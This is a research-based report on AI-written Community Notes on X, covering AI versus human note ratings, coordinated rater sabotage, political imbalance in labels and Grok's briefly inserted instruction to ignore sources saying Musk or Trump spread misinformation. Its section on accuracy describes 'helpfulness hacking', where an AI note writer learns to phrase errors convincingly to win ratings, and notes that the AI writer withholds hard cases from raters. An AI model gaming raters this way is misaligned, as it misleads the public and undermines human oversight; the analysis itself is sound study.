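The Community Writer also checks its notes' ratings every minute and deletes notes it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings if its confidence is high enough. This saves raters' time, but a few hostile early ratings could get a correct note deleted before most raters have seen it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes collaborative notes, a feature X is piloting in which AI drafts a note after users flag a post and contributors rate the draft.

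### AI notes against human notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports the comparison most favourable to AI notes. It covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Raters approved 18.0 per cent of AI notes for display and 8.9 per cent of human ones. Among notes that got a final verdict, they approved 88.8 per cent of AI notes and 68.5 per cent of human ones.

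But the two groups of notes were on different posts. AI writers pick from feeds of posts that users have already questioned, while human writers can add a note to any post, and many of their notes warn about cryptocurrency spam. The verdict-only figures also leave out notes that X's software blocked because their support was too one-sided. Bridging is supposed to detect notes that fail to win over the other side, so excluding them makes both groups look better than they are.

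Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was warranted and to write it. GPT-5-mini declined 29.0 per cent of posts because readers were unlikely to find the post misleading, and another 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence. The researchers collected 1,614 AI notes, 1,332 human notes on the same posts, and 108,169 ratings.

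X displayed 18.02 per cent of the human-written notes and 13.07 per cent of the AI-written ones. But X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI usually started later. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66.0 per cent of the human notes were older than the AI's. AI notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, and the formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

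Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. The first was to model individual ratings, which don't depend on how many others a note received. Politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap was nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but only about one point among right-leaning ones. When the model treats ideology as a continuous scale, raters to the right of roughly +0.55 score AI notes lower than human ones, though the exact crossing point depends on the shape of curve the researchers chose. This matters for a system that needs support from both sides.

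For the other correction, the researchers kept only raters who had rated every note on a post and reran X's scoring program on those ratings. AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant but small difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71.0 per cent of the time.

So raters judged the AI notes at least as good as the human ones, and probably slightly better. GPT-5-mini was a small, cheap model, and the AI writers that X's users see now may well do better. Li and Bakker's writer was at a disadvantage because its notes came late, but the Community Writer is often early. In June 2026, when it and someone else both had a surviving note on a post, its note came first 60 per cent of the time, which may partly explain its high success rate.

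### From many volunteers to a few bots

The AI writers' share of published notes grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) cites an analysis from the autumn of 2025 in which eight bots wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes that became visible each day. The R Street Institute put the share at 13.9 per cent for September to March. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people in charge of them as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Some of those eight were probably X's, because its Community Writer uses several accounts and alone wrote 52 per cent of published notes in June.

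*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that around 40,000 people wrote at least one note a month in late 2024, but that the most productive 1 per cent of authors had written 36 per cent of the helpful notes since the start of that year. Those authors were still separate people with different blind spots, whereas if the Community Writer makes an error about a type of post, it can repeat that error in thousands of notes.

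X's role is also awkward. A founding principle of Community Notes is that users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes appear. Users still make the final decision, but X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, now produces just over half of the notes they approve. Miller and colleagues point out that it uses the same public interface and quotas as everyone else's bots, and that its code and prompts are open for inspection. None of the other labelling systems offers this much openness.

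Miller and colleagues also treat the posts that have only AI notes, 42 per cent of those with a published note, as a sign that people saw the AI's note and were happy with it. Some may have been, but others may have given up trying to beat a bot that arrives first, a loss of motivation that Li and colleagues had worried about in 2025. People don't seem to have stopped writing altogether. Human output held steady at 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026. Going by the Community Writer's June figures, everyone else still proposed about 60,000 notes in four weeks, though that total includes other bots.

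### Helpful and accurate

Raters decide whether a note is helpful, and they may rate a note highly because it sounds fair and links to respectable sources, even if it is wrong. Li and colleagues called this "helpfulness hacking" and listed it first among the risks of their own proposal. A language model trained on ratings learns to write whatever gets good ratings, so if ratings don't match accuracy perfectly, training can widen the gap between them.

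A hypothetical example shows how this could go unnoticed. Suppose an AI writer submits 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate. Raters approve 180 of the accurate notes and 5 of the inaccurate ones, so 2.7 per cent of the published notes are wrong. A new version of the writer is no more accurate but phrases its mistakes more convincingly, and raters now approve 15 inaccurate notes along with the same 180 accurate ones. The number of approved notes rises from 185 to 195, and X's quota formula rewards the increase, even though the share of published notes that are wrong has risen to 7.7 per cent.

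Bridging protects best against errors that favor one side. If a false note flatters the left, right-leaning raters have a motive to look for the mistake. Nobody has that motive when both sides find the mistake plausible. For example, early viewers on both sides took the AI-made picture of the Lavra fire for a real photograph.

The evidence on human-written notes is fairly reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, by Matthew Allen and others, in which 97 per cent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Raters also seem to favour well-sourced notes. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), 7 per cent of the English notes they rated helpful linked to a professional fact-check, compared with 1 per cent of those rated not helpful. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines,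 and the *JAMA* study appeared more than a year before X let AI write notes.

The reasons Li and Bakker's raters gave for their ratings are the most useful evidence on AI notes. Raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (in 58.2 against 51.2 per cent of favourable ratings) and criticised AI notes less often for bias. In lukewarm and negative ratings, however, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 against 22.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance). AI notes got fewer negative ratings, so complaints about errors were probably rarer overall. Still, the reasons suggest that the AI's advantage came mostly from its sources and tone, which a persuasive but false note would also have.

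Li and Bakker matched the links in the notes to reliability ratings of news sites. Links in AI notes scored higher on average than those in human notes, though many links, especially to social media, had no rating. A reliable outlet can still be a bad source for a particular claim. Grok, for example, cited accurate war reports to support a fake video. Some human notes also relied on AI, since 2.6 per cent of them linked to Grok.

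Raters have little time to check AI-written notes. The R Street Institute assumes 1.5 minutes per rating, which is enough to read a note and open a link but not to trace a video to its origin. AI writers label the posts they correct as containing manipulated media three times as often as human writers do. Those labels may be wrong, so the higher rate doesn't show that AI is good at spotting such media, although the R Street Institute takes it as a sign that it is. Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for their AI on posts about AI-generated content.

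Raters catch some obvious mistakes. One AI note placed an incident from September 2025 after the end of Donald Trump's presidency in January 2021, though he was president again when it happened. Another called him a "private citizen". Raters kept both notes off the public site, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

A false AI-written note can spread even if human raters don't approve it. In October 2025, the broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of a large No Kings protest in Boston, and an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a Community Note saying that the footage was from 2017. X never displayed the note publicly, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it circulated. Senator Ted Cruz based a now-deleted post on it, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the video was from that month's protest, and the bot later corrected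 itself. The raters' decision controls only what X displays under a post, and a screenshot of a false draft can look official to someone who doesn't know that most drafts are not approved.

More often, AI notes are accurate but unnecessary. In half of the "not helpful" ratings AI notes received in the R Street Institute's data, raters said no note was needed. One note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Raters are right to judge notes on more than accuracy, since a correction attached to an obvious joke wastes readers' attention and may embarrass the poster.

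The R Street Institute, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all measure success by ratings, so none of them can show whether published AI notes are accurate. An auditor could find out by mixing published AI and human notes, hiding who wrote them, and asking professionals to check each claim and whether the linked source supports it. Repeating this every few months would show whether accuracy falls as the writers get better at pleasing raters. X publishes the notes and the ratings, so the auditor wouldn't need its permission.

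### Too few raters, and some hostile ones

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's open-source scoring program on simulated ratings. They had created the notes and raters, so they knew which notes were helpful. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the program worked very well. It held back 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes, and 7.0 per cent of the notes it published were unhelpful.

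Real raters see only a tiny fraction of all notes. When the simulation copied this pattern, with about 1.8 million ratings spread over 20,000 notes, the program held back more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes in every scenario. In the scenario with the most polarised notes, almost 80 per cent of the published notes were unhelpful.

A small group of saboteurs could do even more damage. Truong and colleagues added raters who deliberately voted down any note they considered helpful enough to publish. X's program is designed to remove people whose ratings often conflict with the final outcome, and this worked while saboteurs were rare. Once saboteurs made up about 12 per cent of raters and consistently voted this way, they changed the outcomes, so the program could no longer identify them and published only unhelpful notes.

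These results depend on simulated raters, and "helpful" in the simulation means a high true value of *h*, which does not measure accuracy. X has since added a second scoring model for notes with few ratings. Taking over the whole system looks difficult in practice. The program had about 605,000 active users a month in late 2024, so 12 per cent of them would be more than 70,000 people. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) says contributors must also have six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record.

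A few dozen hostile votes can be enough to suppress an AI note, since those in the R Street Institute's study received about 55 ratings each on average. Columbia Journalism Review describes an apparent case of this kind of suppression. Shadow of Ezra, an account with more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, had posted a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note correcting it was rated helpful within about three hours. The account then asked its subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day the note lost its helpful status. Other raters might have changed the result anyway, but the reporters found at least 20 more such appeals from that channel and another.

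More ratings per note would help with both problems. AI writers make this harder by producing far more notes to rate. All the AI writers together wrote 8,109 notes in February 2026, whereas in four weeks in June the Community Writer alone submitted notes on nearly 39,000 posts. But AI notes take fewer ratings for each one published. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each published AI note and 908 for each published human one. Miller and colleagues report that in June the Community Writer's notes received 22 per cent of all ratings and made up 52 per cent of published notes.

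The Community Writer saves ratings by submitting notes it expects people to like and quickly withdrawing the others, but this weakens oversight because raters see fewer of the hard cases where their judgement would add most. Laprevotte suggests saving ratings another way, by publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on every measure, as the support behind several notes that X has already published. On data from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and raters judged them about as favourably as the notes that only X's system published. Publishing notes on fewer ratings could also give an organised group less opposition to overcome. Laprevotte's version therefore requires each note to still qualify after one additional full-strength vote against it, which offers modest protection against a group coordinating on Telegram.

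### Notes on Meta's platforms

Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests on Facebook or Instagram. Truong and colleagues used X's program because neither Meta nor TikTok had given them access to its data or algorithm. One of the *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) also said that its analysis of X was possible only because X releases its notes, ratings and code. The Board was then advising Meta on whether to expand its notes program abroad.

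The available figures suggest that Meta's system is small. In the programme's first months, 70,000 contributors wrote about 15,000 notes, and Meta published around 6 per cent of them, or roughly 900. Indicator found that 3.0 per cent of posts debunked by AFP had a note on Instagram and 20.5 per cent had one on X. These figures are a better guide to recall, the share of all false posts that get a note, than Meta's daily totals. Recall may be even lower on both platforms, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent hoaxes, which should also be the easiest for volunteers to notice.

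The Oversight Board's warning about repressive governments and ongoing conflicts makes sense because the bridging formula places all raters on a single axis and treats agreement across it as a sign of quality. In a country divided by language, religion and region as well as party, a note could win support from both ends of the axis while misrepresenting a minority whose members are spread along it. A government that can order its employees to rate notes might fairly easily supply 12 per cent of a small pool of raters. In a war, a correct note about who fired a missile may need approval from people who support the side that fired it.

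If Meta drops its fact-checkers in Latin America after the current test, the notes there may get worse too. Human and AI writers both cite professional fact-checks, and AI writers do so more often. In Li and Bakker's test, 3.9 per cent of the AI's notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7 per cent of human notes. In the R Street Institute's data, AFP's and PolitiFact's fact-checks were also among the sources AI writers cited most. An AI can find an article about a local rumour in Paraguay within seconds, but only if somebody has investigated the rumour and published the result.

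## Whether labels fall unequally on political sides

Elon Musk, who owns X, and Mark Zuckerberg have both defended Community Notes by arguing that professional fact-checkers are biased against Republicans. A complaint like this can mean any of four things:

- One side's posts get labels more often.
- One side's posts get more wrong labels.
- Fact-checkers, users or software pick one side's claims for checking more often.
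- The operator tells the system to favour a side.

Different kinds of political imbalance need different evidence. Anyone who knows which posts carry labels and who wrote them can count labels by party. To find wrong labels, an auditor also needs a reference standard, preferably one that both parties accept. To test whether the choice of claims to check is skewed, an auditor needs a record of the claims that nobody checked. An instruction to favour a side may be visible only to the company's own staff.

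### One classifier and two groups

Suppose two groups of users, A and B, post 10,000 items each. Ten per cent of group A's items are false, as are 5 per cent of group B's. A classifier that doesn't know who belongs to which group catches 80 per cent of the false items in each group and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the acceptable ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 1,000 | 500 |
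| Correct labels | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong labels | 180 | 190 |
| Share of all posts labelled | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 18% | 32% |
| Share of acceptable posts labelled | 2% | 2% |
| Share of false posts labelled | 80% | 80% |

The classifier is equally likely to wrongly label an acceptable post from either group, and equally likely to catch a false one. Only because group A posts more falsehoods can its members complain that their posts are labeled far more often, and members of group B that nearly a third of the labels on their posts are wrong.

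An engineer who made one of these figures equal across the groups would make another unequal. To label 9.8 per cent of group B's posts, the classifier would have to apply 980 labels to a group with only 500 false posts, so at least 480 labels would be wrong. If the engineer instead cut group B's share of wrong labels to 18 per cent while still catching 400 false posts, the classifier would wrongly label about 90 posts, or 0.95 per cent of group B's acceptable posts. A truthful member of group A would then be about twice as likely to get a wrong label as one in group B.

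Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this conflict is unavoidable. Her equation rearranges the earlier formula for precision (*P*), where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged:

*f* = *r* × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *P*) / *P*]

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, *f* must differ between them unless the classifier makes no wrong labels.

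Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The program's developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true, because 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones in the data reoffended. With that difference, a rating equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal errors.

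Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for systems that give scores. Their first condition, applied to posts, is that 30 per cent of the posts scoring 30 per cent are false in each group, and likewise for every other score. The other two are that false posts have the same average score in both groups, and that acceptable posts do too. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same share of false posts, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies to human judges as well as software, so replacing the classifier with fact-checkers or volunteers wouldn't remove the conflict between the conditions.

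Someone therefore has to choose which inequality matters. The last two rows of the table are probably the most useful in a dispute about political bias, because they compare posts that are equally true or equally false, but they are also the hardest to measure.

The share of posts labelled is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't distinguish fair treatment from unfair. Suppose 5 per cent of each group's posts are false and the classifier catches 80 per cent of those, but it wrongly flags 6.1 per cent of group A's acceptable posts and 2 per cent of group B's. It labels 9.8 per cent of group A's posts and 5.9 per cent of group B's, the same shares as the fair classifier. Yet this classifier is biased, and 59 per cent of the labels on group A's posts are wrong.

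### Suspended accounts and the links they shared

Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues examined whether differences in users' conduct could explain differences in the penalties they received. They published the results in *Nature* in 2024, and MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises them. The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly selected 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group.

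Before the election, the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the other group. Eight professional fact-checkers judged quality by rating the trustworthiness of 60 sites (20 mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake).

The researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, to address the objection that fact-checkers lean left and so distrust conservative sites. They again found a fourfold difference, so liberal fact-checkers can't be the explanation, although both kinds of rater could share some other prejudice, such as distrust of sites they have never heard of. The libertarian magazine Reason covered the study as a challenge to JD Vance, who had attributed such disparities to political bias. It also anticipated readers' doubts about the word "misinformation".

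Another objection is that the researchers rated websites rather than individual claims. Unreliable sites also publish many true stories, and many false posts contain no link at all. Suppose 40 of every 100 links shared by one group go to low-quality sites, compared with 10 of every 100 shared by the other. If 20 per cent of the stories on those sites are false, against 2 per cent elsewhere, the first group shares about nine false stories per 100 links and the second about four. The first group then links to low-quality sites four times as often as the second, but shares false stories only about two and a half times as often.

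Critics also suspect that the site ratings are politically slanted. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute, examined more than 11,000 news sources in nine countries, according to ScienceBlog's *Fact-Checker Bias Claims Debunked*. It found no evidence that NewsGuard, which rates outlets for reliability, discriminated against conservative outlets in choosing or scoring them. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion, but an outlet's rating still doesn't establish whether a particular story is true.

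Mosleh and colleagues did have some evidence that conservatives in several countries shared more unambiguously false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. The association between conservatism and low-quality news also appeared in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and surveys, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. In Britain and Germany, conservative politicians linked to lower-quality sources than liberal politicians did. However, "conservative" may be too broad a category for this pattern. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread* reviews earlier work and reports that most studies tie misinformation particularly to far-right groups.

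The suspensions are harder to interpret than the links. Twitter suspended accounts for many reasons besides misinformation, and the people in the sample were unusually political. Rand says that the same argument would apply if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often. The study doesn't rule out bias by Twitter, since a company can treat a group unfairly even if that group breaks the rules more often.

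Penalties for repeat offenders also magnify the effect of differences in conduct. Suppose each member of both groups in the table posts 20 items, and the platform penalises anyone who receives three labels. If the labels are independent of one another, about 31 per cent of group A and 11 per cent of group B will be penalised. Group A receives 1.7 times as many labels but 2.8 times as many penalties, even though the classifier treats every post alike.

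### Notes on Republicans' and Democrats' posts

Community Notes allows a test that doesn't depend on fact-checkers or site ratings. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed on X between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed. When two methods disagreed, or one produced no result, they used GPT-4o mini to infer it from up to 500 of the person's posts.

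About 60 per cent of the proposed notes were on Republicans' posts. Raters approved 10.4 per cent of these, against 6.8 per cent of the notes on Democrats' posts. This left 13,658 approved notes on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats', a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Republicans had written 81.9 per cent of the health posts with approved notes, the highest share for any topic, and 63.7 per cent of those about the economy, the lowest. The two methods for inferring party gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1 when used separately, so the direction of the imbalance is more certain than its size.

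Republicans might receive more notes because they post more. The researchers checked this with a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", written between 2014 and 2024. The Republican share grew considerably after Musk bought the company, but Democrats still posted more. This only partly answers the objection, because users mostly write notes on posts that many people see. If Republicans write more of the widely seen political posts, a sample of all posts is the wrong comparison.

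Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often* raises a different objection, that the study can't show whether Republicans post more falsehoods or Democrats flag Republicans more often out of "political gamesmanship". Renault and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Because bridging requires agreement among raters who usually disagree, partisan flagging should produce many proposed notes but few approved ones. Instead, the imbalance was larger among approved notes than among proposed ones.

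Republicans' posts drew 1.5 times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts, and raters approved those notes about 1.54 times as often, so Republicans' posts received about 2.3 times as many approved notes. Keen Democratic note writers could explain the larger number of proposals, but they can't easily explain the higher approval rate, because extra notes written for partisan advantage should have lowered the approval rate for notes on Republicans.

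But weak notes aimed at Democrats could also produce a gap in approval rates. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and raters approved 13. If Biden's opponents were writing notes with little chance of approval, they lowered the approval rate for notes on Democrats' posts, and the lower rate wouldn't show that those posts were more accurate. After the study adjusted for topic, number of followers and some other features of the account, the odds of approval were still 63 per cent higher for notes on Republicans' posts, but those adjustments don't account for the quality of the notes.

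The sources that notes cite might also tilt the result. *Who Checks the Checkers?* (Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma, 2026) found that note writers mostly cite mainstream news and institutions with a moderate or left-of-centre bias and a good record for accuracy. A conservative could reasonably say that the notes therefore reflect the outlook of the press. The best reply is that notes with credible sources get more agreement from raters, and X won't publish a note without support from the right. But the paper rates credibility by outlet, so its measure has the same weakness as the site ratings in the *Nature* study.

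*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to classify the political leaning of each English-language post in its sample by content rather than author. The model classified 1,360 posts as right-leaning and 904 as left-leaning, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The comparison by author uses a different sample and also counts non-political posts, such as a Republican's false post about a football match.

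Bridging may itself distort the comparison. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and data on political positions in 13 countries. They conclude that the system's design causes it to undermoderate polarising content. The falsehoods that most divide the parties are therefore among the least likely to get a visible note. If one party's falsehoods are more divisive than the other's, the count of published notes will understate that party's share, and the count alone cannot show which party that is.

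Renault and colleagues' data on notes end more than a year before X began allowing AI note writers, so the ratio between the parties could be quite different today.

### Claims that nobody checks

The choice of which posts to check can be unfair even when every label is correct. Suppose each party has a false meme circulating in 5,000 copies, and a fact-checker has time to check only one. Meta's matching software then labels thousands of copies of that meme and none of the other. Neither party's posts are wrongly labeled false, so the unfairness appears only in recall, the share of false posts that get labeled.

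Newsrooms' choices have a large effect on the verdicts they publish. Wack and Warren analysed nearly 116,000 verdicts by 39 organisations and found that fact-checkers had rated only 8 per cent of claims true. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and rated 73.7 per cent true.

Uscinski and Butler's warning about tallies of politicians' falsehoods also applies to parties, because the totals depend on which claims fact-checkers choose to examine. If they examine 300 doubtful claims from one party and 100 from the other, and two-thirds of each are false, the first party gets 200 false ratings and the second about 67. Checking more of the first party's claims may be defensible, for instance if it holds the presidency and more people hear what it says. The *Nature* study avoids this problem because it counted all of its sample's links to rated sites.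 Community Notes has the problem because volunteers choose which posts to write notes on.

### Grok's verdicts and the leanings of language models

In a later study of chatbots on X, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found a similar party difference. Both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts.

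These verdicts cover only posts that users questioned, and users may be quicker to question false posts by Republicans than by Democrats. Still, the results show that the pattern isn't limited to a bot with mostly Democratic users. Musk, Grok's owner, promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI, so he seems unlikely to have tuned it against Republicans.

Training data could introduce a bias that nobody intended. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites several studies in which language models leaned left when discussing American politics. Grok may lean left too. PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a comparison on ten polarising statements in which Grok came out close to GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the models share a slant, the agreement between Grok and Perplexity about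 Republicans' posts is weaker evidence than it looks.

A model's opinions may not affect its verdicts, just as a person who favours higher taxes can still report the current rate correctly. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, write passages for and against each claim to serve as evidence. The model refused to write one kind of passage several times as often as the other, and it declined to write in support of claims about Donald Trump. The final verdicts still remained stable, perhaps because the passages were similar in meaning.

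That is mildly reassuring, but verdicts can stay the same on average and still shift on the disputed claims where a slant would matter most. Results from a small 2024 model are also weak evidence about today's systems, which search the web and choose their own sources.

Those choices can depend on who is asking. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) measured the political balance of the first three articles that AI agents cited from a supplied pool. The citations moved to the right when the user was a Republican or distrusted the media. The agents also cited more articles containing misinformation or conspiracy theories when the user distrusted the media. When the user was identified as a Democrat, the citations moved slightly to the left, a shift distinguishable from zero under one way of scoring. A study that groups verdicts by the poster's party would not detect these differences between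 readers. Two people who ask about the same post could get different evidence and each think the answer is neutral.

### The instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3, users found a new line in the bot's standing instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Grok's maker, xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", that Musk was not involved, and that the company had reversed the change once people pointed it out.

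Babuschkin also said that the system had worked, because xAI lets users read the bot's instructions. He has a point, since outsiders found the line quickly and most companies keep their instructions hidden. But one employee had been able to change what the bot told the public about the company's owner and the president, and the openness helped only afterwards. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) quotes Babuschkin calling the change "obviously not in line with our values".

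The line removed evidence on one side of a question, without telling Grok to call anything true or false. A model could reason perfectly from the remaining evidence and still reach the wrong answer. A general accuracy test would probably have missed the effect. If 1 in 500 test claims concerned whether Musk or Trump spread misinformation, and Grok got all of those wrong, its overall score would fall by 0.2 percentage points.

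xAI changed the instructions again in July 2025, this time telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports. This instruction is broader and easier to defend, because a fact-checker should be wary of opinion in news reports. It could do more damage, though, if it led the bot to discount accurate reporting along with opinion. Neither instruction seems to have turned Grok into a reliable supporter of its owner. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk, for instance on immigration.

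An experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) gives some idea of how much such instructions can change verdicts. It used two fact-checking bots built on GPT-5.1. One was told to reflect left-leaning views and could search only left-leaning outlets, and the other had the same setup for the right. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

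| | Left-leaning bot | Right-leaning bot |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines labelled correctly | 90–91% | 85–91% |
| True headlines labelled correctly | 88–91% | 80–86% |

Both bots were mostly right, and the requirement to consult fact-checkers probably limited their errors. The right-leaning bot failed more often on true headlines, so a platform that turned its "false" verdicts into labels would wrongly label more of them. The totals combine headlines that favour Democrats with headlines that favour Republicans, so they don't show whether a bot made most of its mistakes against one party.

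### Readers who know where a verdict came from

A verdict can also have unequal effects because readers' politics shape how they judge its source. In Renault and colleagues' chatbot study, naming Grok as the source split readers' reactions by party, but naming Perplexity did not. The obvious explanation is Grok's association with Musk.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how people respond to a model after hearing that it is biased against their party. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, 28 per cent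 less than the 1.20-point fall among people who saw no warning.

The warning reduced persuasion by a similar amount among Republicans and Democrats. People who read it wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. They still changed their minds considerably, but 22.1 per cent fully reversed their view, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who read no warning. A politician who calls a fact-checking bot biased can therefore make it less persuasive without showing that any of its verdicts is wrong.

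He and colleagues found smaller differences by party. Their 705 participants could see from the listed news outlets which way each bot leaned, but nobody told them that a bot was biased against their side. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about one point on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8. The bot's politics mattered only when it confirmed a true headline that was far from the reader's views, and only in one of the two experiments. When people could choose a bot, 88.8 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

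When a bot called a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell by about one point, as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. If a biased system more often labels one party's true stories false, readers on both sides are likely to believe many of those labels.

Republicans may accept a verdict from AI more readily than one from a human fact-checker. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, tested how Republicans responded to invented posts that endorsed real statements by Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced engagement with the false posts, but labels from independent fact-checkers did not do so reliably. Labels of all kinds lowered engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 per cent. Engagement included comments, which can be critical, so the effect on support for the posts may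 have been larger.

That result seems to conflict with Martel and Rand's finding that fact-checkers' labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. The tasks were different, though, and Republicans may find it harder to reject a statement by Trump than an ordinary headline. The results of *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) are closer to Martel and Rand's. Conservatives gave false pro-conservative news an average accuracy rating of 4.71 when it had no warning, 2.87 with a warning from a conservative fact-checker and 3.19 with one from a liberal fact-checker. Most of the drop came from having a warning at all, and agreement with the source added a little.

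### How an audit could separate conduct from treatment

An auditor would have to begin with a random sample of each side's posts, including unlabelled ones. A sample drawn from labelled posts, users' complaints or questions to Grok would reflect somebody's choices about what to label, complain about or ask. The auditor should draw a second sample in proportion to views, because one false post seen by five million people matters more than a hundred that nobody reads.

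Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would then judge the posts without seeing the author, the label or one another's answers. They would have time to look up the evidence. The auditor should calculate each side's base rate, recall and share of acceptable posts wrongly labelled, using each group's verdicts separately. If both sets of verdicts show that the platform wrongly labels more of one party's acceptable posts, that party's supporters will have a strong case. If only one set does, the dispute is about which posts are false, and the software may just be following a standard that one party rejects.

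An auditor would need a large sample. With 1,000 posts from each group in the worked example, the auditor could easily distinguish a classifier that wrongly flags 6.1 per cent of group A's acceptable posts from one that wrongly flags 2 per cent. But the sample would contain only about 100 false posts from group A and 50 from group B, so chance alone could produce a gap in recall of nearly 14 percentage points between the groups.

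For chatbots and classifiers, the auditor could also write pairs of claims that differ only in party. One claim might be that a Republican senator missed half of last year's votes, and the other that a Democratic senator did, with both equally false and easy to check. To test for bias based on the poster's party, the auditor could keep the claim the same and change the supposed poster's party, much as AlDahoul and Zaki varied posters' jobs and records. Over many pairs, a consistent difference in verdicts would be unequal treatment, whatever the parties' base rates.

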